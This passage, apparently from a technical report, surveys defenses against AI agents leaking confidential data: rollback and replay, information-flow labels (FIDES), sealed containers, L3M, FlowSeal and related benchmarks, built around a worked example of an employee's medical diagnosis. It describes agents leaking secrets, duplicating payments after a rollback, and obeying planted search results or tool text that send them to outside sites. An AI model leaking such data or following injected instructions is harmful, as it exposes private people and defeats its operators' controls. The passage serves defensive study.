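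Actions outside the session are a more serious obstacle. Restoring a saved state cannot undo the insurance query from step 8 or the message to the hotel agent at step 9, and the hotel agent's session needs cleaning too. Rerunning an action can also do new damage. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500, crashes and returns to a state from before the payment. It then pays again under a new reference number, which the bank accepts as a second payment. Yao and colleagues avoid this by simulating consequential actions during replay instead of carrying them out, and checking them against a record of what has already happened. If the new session leads to a different action, such as booking another hotel, a person has to decide whether to cancel the first one.

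*SafeHarness* (2026) includes long-term memory in each saved state, because corrupted memory would otherwise survive a rollback. If the travel company restores only the conversation, the assistant could read its old note from step 11 and learn about the diagnosis again.

The main experiment used small models, but this matters less for the replay result than for the others. Larger models might leak less often after an instruction or a redaction, although the tests by Xie and colleagues give little reason to rely on that. The argument that replay reaches a clean state doesn't depend on model size. Replay remains untested on long sessions with many tools, real people and services that change from day to day.

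### Replaying Karin's session

The company should first stop the assistant and store a restricted copy of the session as evidence. It should then prepare a version of Karin's file that contains her passport details and nothing about her health. Otherwise, the assistant would open the same file at step 4 and the incident would start again. If human resources has approved a requirement for daytime flights, the company can add it to the booking instructions without giving the reason.

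Next, the program restores the conversation, the long-term memory and any cache to their state at the end of step 3. With a commercial service, this usually means sending a new request with only the messages from the first three steps. The assistant then repeats steps 4 to 12. Its searches can run normally, but the program holds its emails and messages until someone compares them with what the assistant sent the first time.

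The manager should receive the new recommendation in place of the old one, even if it names the same two people. If the manager has already announced the first choice or the company has bought tickets it can't return, a clean session isn't enough, and someone who hasn't seen the diagnosis should review the decision.

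## Limiting what an exposed agent can do

Sometimes an agent needs the sensitive item to do its job. Suppose human resources wants the assistant to take Karin's epilepsy into account when it arranges her flights, hotel and insurance. The assistant can't do that if the session is replayed without the diagnosis, so the company has to let the assistant use the diagnosis and restrict where that information can go.

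Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. The program attaches a taint label to each piece of data, passes the label on to everything computed from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves. Because the check depends on the label rather than the wording, a paraphrase of the diagnosis is still blocked.

### How labels combine

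Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If the manager, the travel desk and human resources (HR) may read the calendar, but only HR may read Karin's medical record, then only HR may read text based on both:

{manager, travel desk, HR} ∩ {HR} = {HR}

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data. Text based on one trusted and one untrusted source counts as untrusted, so a combined label is always at least as strict as each of the original labels.

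Before each tool call, the program compares the data's label with the recipients. Let S be the set of people who may read the data and R the set who would receive it. The call may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S

which means that every recipient is also a permitted reader. Planted text needs a different rule. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model chose it without having read anything untrusted.

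Under these rules alone, the travel desk could never learn anything based on the medical record, not even that Karin needs daytime flights. The company also needs declassification, an approved release that makes a label less restrictive. HR might let the travel desk have the words "daytime flights only" but not the reason.

### Why the restrictions spread

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into FIDES, a planner (the part of an agent program that passes requests between the model and the tools). Ordinary code performs the checks, so the model can't bypass them with persuasive text.

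They did not test the travel example, but their rules determine what would happen. Suppose everyone involved in the trip, including outside booking sites, may read names, dates and passport details, but only HR may read health information. The middle column of the table shows a simple planner that puts Karin's whole file into the context. The right-hand column shows FIDES, which keeps the medical field out of the context and gives the model only a variable name in its place.

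| Step | Whole file in the context | Medical field behind a variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: request, calendar, folder | No restriction within the trip | The same |
| 4: opens Karin's file | The whole context becomes HR-only | The model reads the passport details and the variable's name |
| 5: compares candidates | The comparison is HR-only | No new restriction |
| 6: looks up flights | The check blocks the search | The search goes ahead |
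| 7–9: email, insurance search, hotel message | The check blocks all three, whatever they contain | Each goes ahead if it leaves out the variable |
| 10–11: summary and memory note | Both are HR-only, as is anything based on them | No new restriction |
| 12: recommends two people | The reply reaches the manager by default | The same, but the model has not read the diagnosis |

In the middle column, the check would block an email that contained only names and flight numbers, because the model read the medical record before writing it. The program can't determine which parts of the context affected the wording, so it gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything the model has read. After step 4, the assistant can do almost nothing outside HR.

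Step 12 is an exception because Costa and colleagues check only tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. Replies aren't harmless in this case, because the manager isn't allowed to know the diagnosis. A developer can extend the check to replies, but then the simple planner couldn't deliver a recommendation either.

Costa and colleagues measured how much these restrictions reduce task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and labels for untrusted text. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each planner completed when not under attack.

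| Tasks | Simple planner, no checks | Simple planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks did not reduce the simple planner's performance on travel tasks because the rules allowed many of the travel tools to run after the model had read untrusted text. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o handled variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and averaged 16 percentage points more than the simple planner across all four groups. Today's models would probably do even better.

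With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks, but they excluded planted text that changed only what the agent wrote, such as an instruction to praise a particular tourist attraction. A planted sentence about Karin's insurance could likewise change the assistant's recommendation without breaking any of the rules.

### Hiding the item while still using it

A variable lets the assistant use data it has not read. If HR has approved sending Karin's medical details to the insurer, the assistant can put the variable that holds them in the insurer's form. The program fills in the contents and checks their label against the recipient.

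Some decisions depend on the contents, though. To choose flights, the assistant needs to know whether the record calls for daytime travel. FIDES can ask a separate model that has no tools and restrict its answer to yes or no. The answer still carries the record's label, but its label also marks it as a single yes-or-no value. A company's policy can treat such a small answer as safe to release. Many such answers together can reveal a diagnosis, so the company should also limit the questions.

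This has worked less well where an agent's next step depends on what it reads. Such tasks made up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Some failures were deliberate, as when a user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that an outsider could have edited. The tests hid only untrusted text behind variables, never confidential data, and did not use restricted answers, so they don't show how well an assistant would arrange a trip around a hidden medical record.

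*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to hide confidential data. The agent acts by writing short programs in Scala. When a program opens a protected file, it receives the contents in a sealed container. The program can run calculations on the contents, and the results stay sealed, but the calculations can't write a file, contact a website or have any other outside effect. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks this rule. If the agent prints the container, it sees only the word "Classified" and some asterisks.

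The agent can also pass the container to a second model that the company trusts, perhaps one on its own servers. This model can read the record and return a sealed summary.

The researchers tested this with two agent models, each in 131 trials that included planted instructions and direct requests for secrets. With sealed containers, no secret appeared in either agent's output. When the agents could read the files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%, though MiniMax kept them only 27.3% of the time on the 11 direct or deceptive requests from users. Sealing the files did not reduce how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Claude completed 99.2% with containers and 83.3% without them, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without.

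The system shows sealed contents to the user on a separate screen because it assumes the user is allowed to see them. In the travel company example, the user is the manager, so HR would have to run the session or the company would have to turn that screen off. The design by Odersky and colleagues also allows some indirect leaks. A program could reveal one bit of a secret by running longer when the answer is yes, and the compiler can't control what an outside command does once the agent has started it.

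### Narrower labels and separate agents

If the file is already in the context, the company can try to show that a message doesn't depend on it. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method that looks for the smallest part of the context that would produce a similar response, then has the model write the response again from that part alone. If the assistant can write the travel desk's email from the calendar and the flight list, the new email doesn't need the medical record's label. Another system, RTBAS, uses the model's internal attention values or a second model to estimate which passages influenced the response. These estimates can be wrong, so a label based on them is weaker protection than one that covers the whole context.

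Splitting the work between agents removes the need for the estimate. One agent reads the personnel files and can't contact anyone outside HR. Another makes the bookings and can't open the files. The first sends the second a form with fixed fields, such as the traveler's name, the dates and whether she needs daytime flights. The form is the only release of information HR has to approve.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a system for running many agents. No process that can read private data may also send it. For example, if one step of a plan opens private source code in a container (an isolated environment), that step and all later steps of the plan have no network access. Each agent also needs a software token for every kind of access, and a new agent can't start with more access than the agent that created it.

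The company still has to set the permissions sensibly, because L3M will not stop it from giving one agent both the personnel files and unrestricted internet access. The researchers warn that "bounded authority is not secrecy", since an agent that can read a password can copy it into any file it is allowed to publish.

### Letting a model approve releases

Approving every release by hand would take up much of HR's time, and fixed rules can't cover every message. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which gives most of these decisions to a separate model.

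The company first lists each sensitive record, its owner and the people who may receive it. A program outside the agent's context then intercepts every tool call. It tracks which records the agent has read and sorts the recipients of each outgoing message into trusted, forbidden and unknown. The program allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to forbidden ones. For an unknown recipient, it gives a second model the protected records and the proposed message, and the model answers "safe" or "blocked". The second model doesn't read the agent's conversation, so an outsider who misleads the agent there doesn't also mislead the second model. If the message is blocked, the agent can ask the record's owner for permission.

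In one test, outsiders tried to obtain private data from an agent in 105 scenarios, each run three times. An agent instructed to follow strict steps for obtaining consent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items, while an agent with FlowSeal leaked 0.5%. Agents can also disclose a fact by leaving something out. In a small test of this on live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% with a defense that only advised the agent and zero with FlowSeal.

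FlowSeal's agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defenses, a simpler set of consent instructions than the strict one in the leakage comparison, completed 75.9%.

| Defense | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple consent instructions | 31.8% | 75.9% |
| Strict consent instructions | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Compared with the most useful alternative, FlowSeal scored 3.5 points lower on usefulness but removed nearly all of a 31.8% leak rate. It also added about two cents to the cost of a run and 37% to the delay.

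Most of that usefulness depends on the second model's judgment. When the researchers replaced this model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed every such message, 24.9% of the items leaked. The second model's main mistakes are missing a reworded secret and blocking a message that mentions a record without revealing its contents.

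The harmless tasks did not require the agent to share anything sensitive, so they are a poor guide to Karin's trip. In another test, the agent was supposed to share a record after its owner agreed. FlowSeal's agent did so for 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with the other defenses. Shim and colleagues attribute this to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. But it still asked about three-quarters as often as the others, so there may be other causes. A company that needs its agent to pass medical details to an insurer should test that task before relying on FlowSeal.

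A simpler system removes unnecessary data from each call instead of blocking it. AgentLeak's interceptor did this for messages between agents, using a list of the fields that each task required. The Minimizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses a model instead of a list. It takes the user's task, a description of the tool and the proposed arguments, then removes whatever the task doesn't seem to need.

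On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Minimizer cut the success rate of planted instructions from 57.7% to 18.2%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.0% to 70.0%, because it sometimes removed details that the tool needed. A second filter, which removed suspicious text from tool results before the agent read them, stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. The researchers caution that the benchmark's attacks are weak.

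The Minimizer would probably remove "epilepsy" from a hotel request. It might leave the word in the insurance search, where it looks relevant, because its input doesn't specify who may know the diagnosis. It works best when added to a check on recipients.

### Influence that labels miss

A source can change what an agent does even if little or none of the source's text appears in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of influence, along with reworded content and material that resurfaces from memory in a later session. In one example, an agent normally searches the web and then runs some code. A planted search result states that company rules require agents to submit all results to a certain website first, and the agent does so. The call it makes to that website includes the address from the planted page, but the rest is the agent's own research.

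The NeuroTaint system examines an agent's logs after a run. It first looks for reworded content from the source. If it finds none, it estimates whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had been neutral. This resembles a paired run but uses queries to a model instead of many repetitions of the task. NeuroTaint also tracks sources across sessions, so it could connect the note from step 11 to a report written days later.

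On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. The score combines the share of reported flows that were real with the share of real flows the system reported, and 1 is perfect. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES. Under the rules Costa and colleagues describe, FIDES treats any call the model makes after reading the planted page as untrusted, even if the call copies nothing, so it should block a consequential one. But labels can't separate the calls the page changed from those the agent would have made anyway. NeuroTaint tries to do that, but it can't prevent harm because it runs afterwards.

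Secrets leave a similar gap, which the formal guarantee behind FIDES makes precise. The guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the company's data that differ only in the secret, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means that the two results look the same to someone who may not read the secret. The same g appears on both sides, so the definition compares identical sequences of calls. It doesn't cover a secret that changes which calls the agent makes.

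Suppose the program has stored a completed booking form for each candidate, and none of the forms contains anything secret. After reading the diagnosis, the assistant submits a colleague's form instead of Karin's. The check allows this because the form's label permits it, even though the assistant's choice depended on the diagnosis.

Noninterference, the stricter property on which the paired-run test is based, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues rejected it as impractical because, once the agent has used a tool that might read a secret, it would essentially forbid any call with effects that outsiders can see. A company that uses labels therefore still needs paired runs to find out whether the diagnosis affects who travels.

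### What wrongly blocked calls cost

A check that blocks too much can look very safe, so *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that also counts legitimate work. In the benchmark's simulated shop, customers try to persuade a service agent to break a rule, for example by sending a refund to an unapproved email address. Each attack has at least one matching request that the agent should fulfill, such as a refund to a gift card already on the customer's account.

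For each attack s, let r_s be 1 if the agent explicitly refused the forbidden request and handled the rest of the task safely, and 0 otherwise. Let c_s be the share of the matching legitimate requests that it completed. The score is the average of their product over all N attacks:

score = (1/N) Σ r_s c_s

An agent that refuses everything scores 0 because it completes no legitimate requests. An agent that resists an attack but completes only half of the matching legitimate requests scores 0.5 for that attack.

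The researchers tested two defenses that check a call before it changes any records. Tool-Guard applies rules written in code, while Policy-Guard has a model read the shop's policy and the whole conversation. The table gives averages for six agent models. The agent fails an attack if it breaks the rule or doesn't reach the correct safe outcome.

| Defense | Attacks ending in failure | Score including legitimate requests |
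|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Policy-Guard is slightly better than Tool-Guard against attacks. But it barely improved the combined score overall and lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Tool-Guard improved it for all six models. Policy-Guard's extra protection came with lost legitimate work, though some of that loss may have other causes, because the benchmark doesn't directly count wrongly blocked calls.

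Coded rules work only when a program can check the relevant facts, such as whether an email address is on the customer's account. They miss violations that show up only in the conversation. For Karin's trip, the company can write a rule that lets only HR and the insurer receive the medical field, but it would need a model or a person to recognize that a request for a hotel near a neurology clinic reveals the same information. Whichever it uses, it should test the assistant on legitimate bookings as well as attempted leaks.

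### Which guarantees are proved

The systems differ in how much they promise and in what could make the promise fail.

| System | What it guarantees | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Secret data does not flow directly into a call that its label forbids | A wrong label, or a tool that reads or writes more than the program expects |
| FlowSeal | Content from a protected record does not reach an unapproved recipient | An unregistered record, an outgoing path that the program doesn't intercept, or a mistake by the checking model |
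| Sealed containers | The agent's code cannot send out protected contents | A fault in the compiler or its library, an untrustworthy second model, or a file that nobody marked as protected |
| L3M | A new agent starts with no more access than its creator | A fault in the trusted software, or overly broad permissions from a person |
| Minimizer and Policy-Guard | Nothing | A model's mistake in any single case |

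L3M has the strongest formal support, because a computer has checked the proofs of its main rules. Those proofs cover individual checks, and the researchers state that they have no theorem about the safety of a whole session. Shim and colleagues prove FlowSeal's guarantee, but the proof excludes errors by the checking model, where they expect the remaining leaks. Costa and colleagues formally define explicit secrecy and explain why FIDES provides it, but don't write out a full proof. With sealed containers, the compiler checks every program the agent submits, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's good behavior.

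These guarantees all depend on the data being labeled correctly from the start. If HR stores Karin's diagnosis in a general "notes" field that everyone may read, FIDES will let the assistant email it to the travel desk.

### Keeping the item out of the context

Flow controls don't remove the diagnosis from the agent's context, where it can still affect later choices. When the agent doesn't need to read a sensitive item, the company should keep it out of the context. The agent then has nothing to reveal or use against Karin, the restrictions don't spread, and no model has to judge each message. Storing the item in a variable or sealed container offers much of the same protection, as long as the agent never reads the contents.

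The drawback is that someone else has to do the part of the work that needs the item. For a trip, HR only has to add requirements such as daytime flights to the booking instructions. But if the task were to compare insurance policies clause by clause against Karin's medical history, HR would have to do most of it. A separate agent that reads the history and reports only to HR would then be more practical.

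The order of the work also matters, because a label restricts only the steps that come after it. The assistant opened Karin's file at step 4, before it had compared the candidates or looked up a flight. The company could instead have one agent recommend the travelers using only calendars, skills and passport dates. Once the manager has approved the names, HR's own agent can open the medical record and arrange what Karin needs. If her health might affect whether she can go, someone in HR should discuss it with her, because a label can restrict who learns of the diagnosis but can't determine whether using it is fair.
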